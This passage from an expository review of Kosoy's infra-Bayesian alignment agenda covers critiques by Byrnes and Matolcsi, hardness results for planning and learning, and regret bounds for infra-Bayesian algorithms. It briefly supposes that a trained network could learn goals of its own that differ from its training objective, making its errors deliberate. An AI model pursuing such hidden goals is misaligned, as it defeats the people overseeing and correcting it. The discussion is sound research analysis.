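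Kosoy's claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has vanishing regret under some natural prior is a partial reply. If it is true, learners of the kind Byrnes describes do have regret bounds, and theorists just haven't found them. Metacognitive agents, which experiment on computations, also make Kosoy's programme more similar to what Byrnes describes. However, the proposal assumes that such experiments are nearly always harmless, whereas Byrnes thinks that this sort of trial and error produces dangerous goals. A regret bound for a metacognitive agent would largely settle the matter, but nobody has proved one.

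In the comments on Byrnes's assessment, a reader described Kosoy's method as solving the entire problem for humans assumed to have many nice properties, then removing those properties one by one, and Kosoy accepted the description. An early protocol required the user's best action to be the most likely one. Delegative reinforcement learning requires less, and timeline-driven learning requires even less. This is a sensible way to work, but these steps all relax assumptions about the human, so they don't address Byrnes's complaint, which is about the learner.

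Byrnes stated all this with low confidence and wanted Kosoy to continue. He thought infra-Bayesianism could still help clarify concepts and prove theorems even if it is intractable in practice.

### Matolcsi on the distance from the ideal

David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism during a three-and-a-half-month fellowship and published a mostly critical review in February 2023. The review explains well why anyone would study ideal agents. Nobody can easily look at the artificial neurons of AlphaZero, a neural-network chess program, and predict how it will answer an opening, and the same goes for Garry Kasparov's brain. But both play roughly like minimax, an algorithm that follows every line of play to the end. Minimax is far too slow to run, but one can prove that it won't fall for scholar's mate, a four-move trap for beginners, so it is reasonable to expect that AlphaZero and Kasparov won't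 either.

Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AIs will be close enough to any ideal for this to work. They might be about as capable as Napoleon and Edward Teller (a designer of the hydrogen bomb) combined, and also able to copy themselves. Napoleon had some fairly consistent goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but he was an approximate Bayesian only in a very weak sense. Understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decisions would not have helped British generals predict his movements or helped his schoolteacher raise a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expects the first transformative AI to be a "heuristic kludgery-machine" like Napoleon, but with stranger heuristics.

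*Against strong bayesianism* makes a more general argument of this kind. It rejects the idea that Bayesian reasoning is an ideal that should shape how people think about less capable agents, human or artificial, though it does not object to Bayesian statistics.

Kosoy guesses that infra-Bayesian theory will still give useful insights into real systems if one views them as approximate infra-Bayesian agents. Regret measures an agent's results, so a messy collection of heuristics can in principle satisfy a regret bound even if its internal workings don't resemble the ideal agent's. But someone would have to prove the bound for those particular heuristics. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, which make it easy to say what AlphaZero approximates.

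Engineers could reduce the distance by deliberately building the first transformative AI on principles they understand, or theorists could learn enough about deep learning to explain how it approximates an ideal agent. Matolcsi is sceptical of both, arguing that training methods nobody understands will probably produce transformative AI first, and that a successful theory of deep learning might look as little like an ideal agent as a successful theory of the brain would.

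Matolcsi also questions how much infra-Bayesianism relaxes the demands on an agent's hypotheses. The hypotheses no longer have to describe the whole world, but they may still have to be infeasibly detailed for the agent to do well. Knowing that every even-numbered bit is zero is enough to win bets on those bits, but running a hospital requires knowing a great many regularities, and a worst-case guarantee based on only a few of them could be too weak to be worth having. Kosoy's examples of cars and programming languages suggest that simple partial descriptions can be useful, but they don't show that a manageable number of them would be enough for a general agent.

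The review's other main complaint was that the agenda had many definitions and conjectures, but very few useful properties that researchers could prove for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. In the more technical *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which contains the counterexamples about agents outside their hypothesis class, Matolcsi called the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but thought the theory might plausibly bring researchers closer to the goal. Matolcsi did not blame Kosoy for the weak results, since basically only two people had worked on hard problems for a few years. Kosoy conceded in the comments that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was a desideratum and not a concrete algorithm, but pointed to good regret bounds for some natural classes and thought it very likely that algorithms exist for richer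 worlds with hidden states.

This complaint is now partly out of date. Appel and Kosoy have proved further regret bounds, and Kosoy and Pathak have a polynomial-time learner for a special case. Ogren's bridge transform removes the monotonicity principle, which had led Matolcsi to consider infra-Bayesian physicalism basically a failed framework. These results don't affect the argument about Napoleon, because it would apply even if the theory were complete.

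Matolcsi is also wary of what would happen if the agenda succeeded. An AI that maximises a fixed goal very competently may discover a fact about the universe that its designers never imagined and draw a terrible conclusion from it. Matolcsi would prefer an AI with short-term, local goals that reports such a discovery and lets people decide. Kosoy does not claim to have answers to all the strange cases, but thinks that at the present level of understanding, working out the mathematics is usually more productive than arguing about them in words. Whether a theorem could cover situations that nobody has thought of depends on how broad its hypothesis class is, so this concern also depends on finding a prior that is both broad and feasible.

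### If the final system is a trained network

Kosoy's plan allows for the possibility that engineers will end up building a system only loosely based on the theory. If that system is a trained network, the agenda may depend on the same training methods as the approaches it was meant to improve on. No single critic has made this argument in full, but Byrnes makes part of it, and another part comes from a 2025 discussion.

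Suppose theorists finish the definition of physicalist superimitation and turn it into a loss function, and engineers train a very large network to minimise it. The theory describes what happens if an algorithm does well on this objective throughout a broad class of worlds, but the engineers know only that their network did well on the training data. A network with a different goal could have achieved the same score. To rule this out, they would have to look inside the network, test it on adversarial inputs or prove something about the training process. They would need to do the same if the objective were simply the approval of human raters, so the theory would have given them a better objective without a better way to ensure that the network pursues it.

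A program with verified guarantees would avoid this dependence, but it requires a frugal prior or something similar. The looser version depends entirely on the argument that the differences between the theory and the network don't matter. That argument could still be valuable, for example if the theory shows which kinds of failure to test for. But it would have to cover the possibility of a learned agent with its own goals, since this is one of the main ways a trained network could differ from the algorithm in the proof.

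In 2025 Demski listed infra-Bayesianism, with a "totally groundbreaking implementation", among the technologies that might give AI companies a safer alternative to current systems. A commenter replied that any version able to compete with language models would probably be a change to the loss function, the optimiser or the software around the model, with some theoretical justification, to make the model generalise more cautiously. The commenter expected that most of the theorems would then not carry over, leaving a general pessimism under uncertainty. The commenter offered this as something to keep in mind when choosing which parts of the theory to develop, not as a criticism of it.

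Kosoy rejected the premise, replying that a safer language-model agent is not usually the route to aligned AI that Kosoy has in mind. Kosoy's best guess is still physicalist superimitation. In Kosoy's view, researchers first need a theory of agents that they can use as engineers use information theory to design communication systems. Kosoy also declined to discuss heuristic implementations of infra-Bayesianism in public, because publishing such ideas might be dangerous. The commenter accepted this reason but noted that it kept the conversation from making meaningful progress. Outsiders also can't judge how much of the guarantee a heuristic version would keep if nobody describes one.

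Demski thought the commenter lacked imagination. Some architectures close to current ones might learn a model of the world and plan with it, instead of getting rewards for whole chains of reasoning, which could make them more transparent. Demski also distinguished a network that has learned to make good inferences from one that optimises for a goal, although good inference involves some agency in principle.

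That distinction affects how much of a system the proofs could cover. Byrnes points out that in timeline-driven learning, a network could learn to predict the user by ordinary supervised learning, and a simple algorithm would then choose the action. Byrnes grants that such a system would be safe if its predictions were accurate enough and its computations had no side effects. If networks can predict well without acquiring goals, the proofs could cover the choice of actions, and the guarantee would depend on the size of the prediction errors. But Byrnes objects that a predictor this good would need goals, so its errors might not be accidental.

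## Can an agent with a rich model of the world learn and plan in polynomial time?

Kosoy's programme needs a class of worlds that is rich enough to describe reality but structured enough for an agent to learn and plan in polynomial time. Complexity theorists have shown that many natural classes are too rich for this. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, such as working out who can force a win in a long two-player game. The results below depend on the assumption, shared by nearly all complexity theorists, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problem.

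### Planning in a known world

Planning is easiest when the agent knows the MDP and can list its states. The agent works backwards from the last step and stores the best action for each state at each step, which makes 40,000 entries for 1,000 states and 40 steps. This takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, according to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011).

Planning is much harder when a short description covers an enormous number of states. According to the same survey, planning in worlds described by yes-or-no features is PSPACE-complete (PSPACE-hard, but no harder), even if the agent knows all the rules and the outcome of every action is certain. The problem is still NP-complete if each action depends on only one feature and changes only one.

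These results mean that a frugal compositional language has to restrict how interactions combine. Compositional polytope MDPs avoid the hardness partly by keeping side-by-side parts independent. An operation that let any part affect any other, even in very simple ways, would bring the hardness back.

Hidden information makes planning hard even when the number of states is small. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only clues about the state, so its best action may depend on everything it has seen. With two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion histories after 40 steps. Simulating any one of them takes only 40 steps, but a plan has to account for all of them. Finding the best plan over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) confirms that this holds for both exact and approximate planning,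 even if the agent has to consider several possible POMDPs.

Some hardness results of this kind are less worrying than others. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning can remain PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. The proof relies on the chance that the agent never sees it, which over 40 steps is about one in a trillion. An agent that ignored this possibility would fall only negligibly short of the optimum. The proof therefore doesn't show that near-optimal planning is hard in such worlds, and a planner that prepares only for short gaps between sightings should do almost as well as the best one.

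### Traps

An agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in faces a hidden-information problem even if it sees every state. If there are no traps, it can learn which MDP it is in by trial and error. With traps, approximating the Bayesian ideal is NP-hard, and according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* this is true even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses with few states.

"Small" has to mean a number that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With ten deterministic hypotheses, the agent only needs to remember the current state and which hypotheses still fit its observations. There are at most 1,024 combinations of these hypotheses, so ordinary backward planning works. With a hundred hypotheses, there can be about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many for this method.

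Suppose a doctor has a patient with one of a hundred diseases. Each disease has a cure that kills anyone who has a different disease. Each test comes back positive for some diseases and negative for the rest, and there is time for only seven tests. Seven tests can distinguish up to 128 cases, but whether the available tests can distinguish these hundred diseases depends on how their results overlap, and the general version of this problem is NP-hard. If a wrong cure merely wasted a day, the doctor could try all the cures in turn and lose at most 99 days, which averages out to almost nothing per day over a long enough treatment. Regret bounds are much easier to achieve without traps because the agent doesn't need the best possible plan for finding out what it needs to know.

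Kosoy left open whether planning with traps is even harder than NP. Bovy and colleagues prove and review results that nearly answer this question for planning over a fixed number of steps. If all hypotheses are deterministic, the problem stays within NP. A given plan leads to exactly one history under each hypothesis, so a plan for a hundred hypotheses needs at most a hundred branches, few enough to write down and check quickly.

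Chance events make the branches multiply. For a list of fully observable MDPs with random transitions, finding the policy with the best worst-case reward is PSPACE-complete. Exact Bayesian planning over such lists can't be much easier, because a fast Bayesian planner could be used to solve this problem too. The best worst-case reward equals the lowest Bayesian value over all weightings of the hypotheses, and standard methods could find this minimum quickly if the planner could quickly calculate the Bayesian value for any given weights. The prospects for approximation therefore look considerably worse when the hypotheses involve chance, as any realistic ones would.

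### Too little data

The password game shows that an agent can also fail for lack of data. A faster computer wouldn't help, because nothing the agent has seen contains information about the password.

The game doesn't need a large world either. In a regular decision process, what can happen next depends on the state of a finite machine that reads the agent's history, and the agent has to work out what the machine is. For a binary password of 41 digits, about 80 states are enough to record how many digits the agent has typed and whether they have all been right. Ronca and De Giacomo proved that agents can learn regular decision processes if acting at random gives them a good chance of reaching every state.

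This assumption excludes the password, since random typing gets all 41 digits right about once in two trillion attempts. But it also excludes most skilled work, because random typing almost never produces a working program. Kosoy considers the assumption an interesting starting point but clearly not general enough. A better one would have to allow the program, which an agent can work towards in small steps, while still excluding the password, which it can only guess.

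### Enough data but too little computing time

For many classes of worlds, a modest amount of data is enough for learning, but the only known learning algorithms take far too long to run. Theorists call this a computational-statistical gap. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating bounds on sample complexity as targets and checking separately whether any feasible algorithm can reach them.

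Tabular MDPs, which have a manageable list of states, have no such gap. An efficient learner adds a bonus to the reward of states it has rarely visited, so it explores them until the bonus shrinks. The same method works for linear MDPs, whose transitions and rewards depend linearly on a list of known features.

With weaker assumptions, a gap can appear between the number of samples an agent needs and the computing time it needs. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that knows d features and knows that, under the best policy, the value of every state and action is a weighted sum of them. With unlimited computing time, the agent can find the weights from a number of samples polynomial in d, however many states there are, by comparing every possible set of weights with what it has seen.

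Kane and colleagues turn logical formulas into worlds of this kind. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the formula's variables and a clause that the assignment violates, such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". The agent can flip any one of that clause's three variables. At least one of them differs from its value in the solution, so some flip always brings the agent closer. The agent gets a large reward at the solution and almost nothing elsewhere. An algorithm that found a good policy in polynomial time would therefore solve the formula. No such algorithm exists unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP.

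The best policy is simple. An agent 25 flips from the solution can reach it in 25 steps. But if only one flip in three helps, an agent choosing at random takes this direct route about once in 850 billion attempts.

The transitions in these worlds are deterministic, and a variant of the proof needs only two actions per state. So the difficulty comes from assuming linearity for the best policy alone, rather than from chance or a large number of options. Two algorithms avoid this difficulty by making stronger assumptions. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) requires the value of every policy to be linear in the features. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) instead requires that looking one step ahead from any linear estimate of value gives another linear estimate. Both algorithms are efficient if the transitions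 are deterministic.

The algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues builds a small set of policies for each step of the task in turn. The features of these policies can be combined to give those of any other policy. With 50 features, 50 policies per step are enough, regardless of the number of states. The agent can then estimate the weights from these policies' results and use those weights to plan. This works even when there are too many actions to list, provided that a subroutine can pick the best action for given weights. Earlier efficient algorithms needed either a small number of actions or a much more demanding subroutine. The case with both random transitions and many actions is still open.

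This is progress, and it shows that a modest change in assumptions can make an infeasible problem feasible. But someone has to supply the features that make values linear, and finding them may be most of the work for an agent that has to make sense of an unfamiliar world.

### Exploration and prediction

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) shows why trained networks might not supply what these algorithms need, even if they already find good features by themselves. The paper studies block MDPs, where the agent sees a rich observation, such as a camera image, that reflects only which of a small number of underlying situations the agent is in. An unknown decoding function maps observations to situations. If the agent knew this function, it could treat the world as a small MDP.

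The number of samples the agent needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible decoding functions, but the running time of the general algorithms grows with the number of functions. If the decoder is a neural network, that number is exponential in the number of neurons. Learning to decode is infeasible in the worst case, even when the agent only has to predict labels for images it is given. Engineers routinely train networks to do this, however, so a hardness result that depends on that worst case has little practical relevance. Golowich and colleagues therefore ask whether reinforcement learning is still hard if prediction is easy.

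Their answer relies on a standard problem in cryptography. Someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each with a label that says whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but nearly half of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that finding the positions becomes infeasible as the share of wrong labels approaches one half. Assuming a version of this, Golowich and colleagues construct worlds where exploring takes much longer than predicting. If the size of the problem is 1,000, for example, the ratio can be at least 1,000², 1,000³ or any other fixed power, depending on the construction. (The size here is the product of the number of steps, actions and situations and the logarithm of the number of decoding functions.)

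A second theorem covers agents that pursue a reward. No efficient algorithm would work for such agents in all block MDPs, even if they could call a subroutine that solved the prediction problem perfectly and took no computing time. In several special cases, however, good prediction is enough to make an efficient algorithm possible.

This weakens the argument that trained networks may already be the algorithms Kosoy is looking for, since the evidence for it is mostly about prediction. An agent has to choose its own data, which in the worst case is harder than prediction.

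### Worst cases over a set of worlds

Infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case over a set of possibilities. Operations researchers have studied a closely related problem, robust MDPs, since the mid-2000s. In a robust MDP, the agent knows the states and rewards but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that whether planning is feasible depends on the shape of this set.

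A boat travels to an island and back in an unknown steady current, which makes one leg last four hours and the other two. The trip always takes six hours, but a planner who assumes the worst for each leg separately will allow eight. A set of possible models is called rectangular if it lets nature choose in each state independently of its choices elsewhere. If the set is also convex, an agent can find the best policy in polynomial time by the usual backward planning, with an extra step at each state to work out nature's worst choice there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains the connection by treating the problem as a game between the planner and nature.

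Planning is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones. The proof uses a chain of states with a single action, so there is nothing to decide and the only task is to calculate the worst case. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how linear constraints link the unknown probabilities in different states, so that finding the worst case amounts to solving a hard integer programme.

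*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are essentially the only ones that allow backward planning. Whenever backward planning works for another set, a rectangular set gives the same results.

The simplest kind of infra-Bayesian MDP is rectangular, meaning that it assigns a separate set of distributions to every state and action. Planning with one such hypothesis is feasible if there are few states. However, much of what people know about the world links different states. For example, the strength of gravity, the reliability of a supplier or the direction of a current is much the same from one state to the next, and a rectangular set can't express this.

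The agent could instead keep two hypotheses, one for each direction of the current, and learn which is true. This works well if a wrong guess wastes only a few hours. But if a wrong guess could sink the boat, the agent has to plan for both directions from the start, and worst-case planning over a list of MDPs is PSPACE-complete in general. So infra-Bayesian methods can avoid some of the hardness by ignoring links between states or by learning them, but where there are traps, they have much the same problem as Bayesian methods.

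### Why approximation is no automatic escape

Many of these problems, including planning in POMDPs, are as hard to approximate as they are to solve exactly. The same is true of Bayesian inference.

Suppose someone secretly tosses 50 fair coins and tells an agent only that the results satisfy a formula. The agent has to estimate the probability that the first coin shows heads. If only one combination of results satisfies the formula, that probability is 0 or 1, and even an estimate that is off by 0.4 is enough to tell which. One such estimate for each coin gives the whole combination. Kane and colleagues start from formulas of this kind and cite a theorem by Valiant and Vazirani, which shows that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves them all unless NP = RP. So even very crude Bayesian inference is infeasible in general.

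The hardness depends on what the agent has observed. A program could simulate the 50 tosses many times and keep the results that satisfy the formula. If the formula had only one solution, the program would keep about one result in 10¹⁵. If a tenth of all combinations satisfied it, 1,000 simulations would give about 100 usable results, enough for a decent estimate. But an agent that has run for a long time has seen a sequence of events that was extremely improbable in advance, so plain simulation soon stops working. Learners for small MDPs don't have this problem because a table of counts summarises everything they have seen, and a richer prior would need an equally convenient summary.

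Approximation helps when it changes the standard of success, as regret bounds do for small MDPs without traps. But the agent must be able to recover from its errors, and in a world with traps it may have no chance to correct its estimate.

### Agreement about many objectives

An aligned agent also has to find out what people want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes, whatever computing power the participants have. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until they give similar estimates for each of M objectives. Any two of them must agree to within ε with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they need to exchange at least on the order of

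M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many objectives require twice as many bits, and twice as many participants require four times as many.

This growth is slow, but Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable because the number of objectives could itself be enormous. If every possible state of the world needed its own objective, a world with 40 yes-or-no features would need about a trillion of them. This seems too pessimistic, because human values presumably also have some structure. For example, someone who dislikes pain doesn't need a separate objective for every situation in which pain might occur.

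The number of states matters more directly in another of Nayebi's bounds. It applies when the participants start with different beliefs, each bit of a message changes the probabilities only by a limited factor, and the participants first work out a common prior in a particular standard way. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to the number of states, even for a single objective. This would be prohibitive for a rich world, but the theorem doesn't rule out methods that use a compact description of the world.

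Physicalist superimitation has one user and one utility function, so M = 1 and N = 2, and the general bound requires only on the order of log(1/ε) bits. The protocol also infers the user's goals from what the user is and does, instead of exchanging estimates. Nayebi's results are therefore a minor obstacle to Kosoy's single-user plan, though they would matter more for an AI that serves a large group.

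Nayebi also argues that finite samples from a large space of tasks will miss rare but very harmful cases. If a failure occurs in one task in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Nayebi recommends focusing oversight on the most safety-critical cases, but this requires knowing which cases those are.

### What hardness shows about real environments

Worst-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm works for every member of a class, but the members an agent actually meets may still be easy. Finding a solution to a logical formula is NP-hard, yet engineers routinely solve formulas with enormous numbers of variables when they check chip designs, because those formulas are highly structured. Likewise, Kane and colleagues' proof uses worlds built to encode arbitrary formulas, and few people expect ordinary environments to do that.

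Still, not all the results are contrived. Cryptography depends on problems that are hard on average, and the secret-positions problem behind the result on exploration is hard for a randomly chosen secret. If modern cryptography is secure, some short programs produce output that no efficient learner can distinguish from random noise. A frugal prior therefore can't consist of all worlds that are easy to simulate, whatever the learning algorithm.

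That may be an acceptable loss. An intelligent agent needn't be able to read an encrypted hard disk without the key. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could leave the disk's contents unspecified and still describe its weight, price and owner. The more worrying results concern ordinary features of the world, such as interacting objects, hidden information and irreversible mistakes. Each can make planning infeasible by itself, and a rich model needs all three.

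A positive answer would be a learning algorithm for worlds that have short descriptions and interacting parts, and that the agent only partly observes. It would have to run in time polynomial in the length of the description, and its regret bound would have to leave out only losses that nobody could avoid, like those in the password game. The first version could exclude traps. A similar result for compositional polytope MDPs would be a useful step but wouldn't answer the question, because the parts of those MDPs don't interact.

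A convincing negative answer would also need new results. They would have to cover a class of worlds that no realistic prior could leave out, such as worlds made of a few hundred objects that follow simple laws and affect only their neighbours. Theorists would have to show that near-optimal behaviour is infeasible in typical members of this class, and that partial descriptions of these worlds don't help. The known hardness results mostly concern broader classes or carefully constructed worlds, while the known algorithms need short lists of states, ready-made features or parts that don't interact. Kosoy is betting that the real world falls in the large gap between these results, and that learning and planning in it are feasible.

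## What the infra-Bayesian algorithms proved and built so far can do

Infra-Bayesian algorithms so far close only a small part of this gap. Kosoy and colleagues have proved regret bounds for bandits, for robust MDPs with few states, and for a kind of prediction. Most of these results bound how much data an agent needs but not how much computing time. The first program that runs an infra-Bayesian agent appeared in May 2026, and it handles only problems in which the agent's actions don't affect later rounds.

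### Bandits with infinitely many actions

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who treats the same patient every month by choosing the doses of several drugs, so there are infinitely many possible treatments. In any month the patient may have any of three symptoms, A, B and C. The doctor knows from studies how the chance of A depends on the doses, except for one number that differs from patient to patient. The doctor also knows how the chance of C depends on the doses and on whether A and B are present, except for four more such numbers. Nobody understands B, which may depend on the patient's whole history.

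Ordinary bandit algorithms assume a fixed chance of B for each treatment. Adversarial bandit algorithms allow that chance to change from month to month, but with infinitely many treatments they require the reward to vary in some regular way with the doses, which is not guaranteed here. In Kosoy's approach, a hypothesis specifies the five unknown numbers and leaves B unspecified. The hypothesis's credal set contains every distribution of symptoms that agrees with those numbers.

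Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (short for imprecise upper confidence bound), is optimistic, like many bandit algorithms:

1. Start with all hypotheses as candidates.
2. Find the candidate with the highest worst-case value, and the action that achieves it.
3. Repeat this action and average the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to narrow down the candidates substantially.
4. Drop the candidates that fit the average too badly, and return to step 2.

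As long as the true hypothesis remains a candidate, its value can't exceed that of the chosen one. So if the rewards are as good as the chosen hypothesis implies, the agent has no regret. If they are worse, the outcomes contradict that hypothesis, and the agent can narrow its list. The averaging is necessary because nature may pick a different distribution from the credal set in every round. All these distributions satisfy the same linear equations, so their average does too, and the random error in the observed average shrinks with more rounds.

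Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over N rounds is at most of the order of

(R / sine) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N,

plus a term that hardly grows with N. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of independent equations that define a credal set. The number of actions doesn't appear, because the algorithm only ever plays actions that are best under some hypothesis.

The other two parameters, R and a sine, measure how badly small errors can mislead the agent. R is like the condition number of a matrix, and it is large when the equations are much more sensitive to some changes in the outcome than to others. The sine is that of the angle at which a credal set meets the edge of the space of possible outcomes. Suppose this space is a disc of radius 1 and each hypothesis allows the outcomes on a straight line across it. Moving a line near the centre by 0.009 hardly changes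 its length. But if the line is 0.99 from the centre, the same move outwards shortens it from 0.28 to 0.09, so a tiny error about the line's position becomes a large error about the worst case. The sine is close to 1 for the central line and about 0.14 for the outer one.

Kosoy's results imply that in the medical example the sine is 1 and R is at most 12, which are good values. Even with these values, if rewards range from −1 to 1, the bound with Kosoy's explicit constants falls below the largest possible loss only after more than ten trillion monthly treatments. The bound is therefore no use to a doctor, though the algorithm might do far better than the bound guarantees.

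Kosoy also proved lower bounds, which show that any bound of this kind has to depend on Z, R and the sine, though perhaps less steeply. Whether W has to appear is unknown. Because of one of these lower bounds, the credal sets have to come from equations. If hypotheses are inequalities, for example that the outcome lies on one side of some plane, there are cases in D dimensions where no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, which is not much better than learning nothing. Requiring equations is a real restriction, since people often know only that something is at least a certain size.

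Regret can also grow much more slowly than √N. This happens when any over-optimistic hypothesis that leads the agent to a poor action allows outcomes for that action that differ by at least some gap g from those the true hypothesis allows. The agent then soon notices the error, and its regret grows only in proportion to ln N. Between a million and a hundred million rounds, √N grows tenfold, while ln N grows by only a third. However, the coefficient of ln N can be very large. For a game in which two players have three moves each, it is about 255,000/g, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

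Kosoy left the computing time of IUCB for later work. In step 2, the agent must search over all remaining hypotheses and all actions, with a worst-case calculation inside the search. To know when step 3 is finished, it must find the candidate that fits the average least well. This means maximising a distance over a high-dimensional region, a type of problem that can take exponentially long. Nobody knows an efficient method for the problems that IUCB can learn, outside the special case that Kosoy and Pathak solved.

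### Learning from a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy developed a more general theory in 2025. It starts from the fact that an action can bring the agent reward, information or both. A problem is hard if the agent can keep losing reward without finding out which model is right. They measure this with a quantity they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, adapted from work by Dylan Foster and colleagues on ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning. For a belief B and a small tolerance ε, it is

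min over p, max over μ of E[V(M) − r(a)], subject to E[D²(B(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε².

Here p is a probability distribution over actions a, and μ assigns weights to the models M. V(M) is the best worst-case reward under M, and r(a) is the reward the agent expects from action a given its belief. The agent looks for a way of acting that loses little under any model it can't yet distinguish from its belief.

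The distance D is asymmetric. If a model allows any chance of reward above 50 per cent, a forecast of exactly 80 per cent is at distance zero from the model, because the model permits that forecast. But the model is at a positive distance from the forecast, because it also permits other chances, such as 60 per cent.

In each round, the agent forms a belief, calculates the minimizing p, draws an action from it, and drops the models that have been too far from its beliefs for too long. Over T rounds, its regret is at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus a term for forecasts that were too optimistic. The tolerance ε shrinks as T grows. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to some power of ε and the forecasts are good enough, regret grows as a power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve that regret rate. So, ignoring computing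 time, the coefficient largely determines which problems an agent can learn at a reasonable rate.

The forecasts come from a simulated prediction market in which each model has a bettor who starts with some money. The algorithm sets the market's odds so that the total amount of money stays the same whatever happens. If a model is true, its bettor makes a profit whenever the market's forecast lies well outside the model's credal set. No bettor can end up with more than all the money, so the market can't make this error very often. With K models, the total squared error is at most ln(2K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million models and δ = 1 per cent, this bound is about 19, and doubling the number of models adds only about 0.7.

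An extra bettor, which always bets on lower rewards, limits how much the agent overestimates rewards. Suppose the true model implies that a slot machine pays at least 70 per cent of the time. The machine pays 80 per cent of the time, but the market keeps forecasting 90. This forecast is consistent with the true model, so that model's bettor can't profit from the error, and without the extra bettor the agent would keep overrating the machine. The extra bettor does profit, so the total overestimate over 10,000 rounds is at most about 470 (for rewards between 0 and 1 and the same δ), or less than 0.05 a round.

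Garrabrant's logical induction is based on the same principle. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which announced these results, presents the connection as a reason for confidence, because both theories grew out of attempts to understand uncertainty about logic. It adds that a fuller treatment would need metacognition.

For the linear problems that IUCB handles, the new method replaces the factor Z² in the bound with Z. If there are finitely many models, it also allows any convex credal sets, including those that come from inequalities. The lower bound for inequalities concerns a continuum of models, so it doesn't contradict this result.

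Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their algorithm is efficient. When there are finitely many models and outcomes, each calculation of the market's odds is a convex optimisation, which standard methods handle well. But the algorithm needs a separate bettor for every model. For an infinite class, it needs a finite grid of models that comes close to every member, and Appel and Kosoy's estimate of the grid's size is exponential in Z. In the medical example, where Z is 10, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a grid of up to about 10⁵⁰ models. The current algorithm's computing time depends on this number, although its data requirement depends only on the logarithm, which is about 115.

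### Several steps at a time

A robust MDP has states, so an action can affect what the agent is able to do later. Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode of H steps as one round, in which the agent's "action" is its choice of policy for the episode. With S states, A actions and T episodes, their regret bound is

H · √(S³ · A · T),

again up to logarithmic factors. Because the agent starts afresh in each episode, traps remain outside the theory.

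The benchmark is the best worst-case reward, which makes the problem learnable. Most work on adversarial reinforcement learning uses a stronger benchmark, the policy that would have been best in hindsight, but Tian and colleagues had shown that regret against that policy is exponential in episode length in some robust MDPs.

Tian and colleagues also have an algorithm for this setting, which *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* points out is computationally efficient. Its bound is H² · (S · A · T²)^(1/3), or H times less if one scales the rewards as Appel and Kosoy do. This bound is lower than Appel and Kosoy's at first but grows faster with the number of episodes. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bound becomes lower only after about 20 million episodes.

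No one yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order √T with a coefficient polynomial in H, S and A. Another algorithm does so for two-player games, but it has to observe the opponent's moves. In a robust MDP, the "opponent" stands for everything the agent doesn't understand about the world, so the agent has no moves to observe.

Planning is easier than learning here. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* illustrates this with a conservation group protecting a tiger population. The tigers' chance of dying out locally in a given year is 6 per cent if the group fights poaching and between 8 and 20 per cent if it does nothing, depending on conditions that nobody can measure well. The probabilities in each state can vary independently of those in other states, so the usual backward planning is feasible, and the group only needs to check the worst probability in each range.

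The theory also extends to worlds where the agent doesn't see the state. Any basic infra-Bayesian hypothesis, meaning one that uses only credal sets, is equivalent to a robust MDP with hidden states. The proof uses a separate state for every combination of an environment and a complete history, so it shows that the framework is general but doesn't provide a model that a planner could compute with.

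### Prediction with partial descriptions

In Kosoy's work on ambiguous online learning, hypotheses and predictions are sets of permitted outcomes, with no probabilities. This makes the algorithms simpler, and Kosoy gives two of them.

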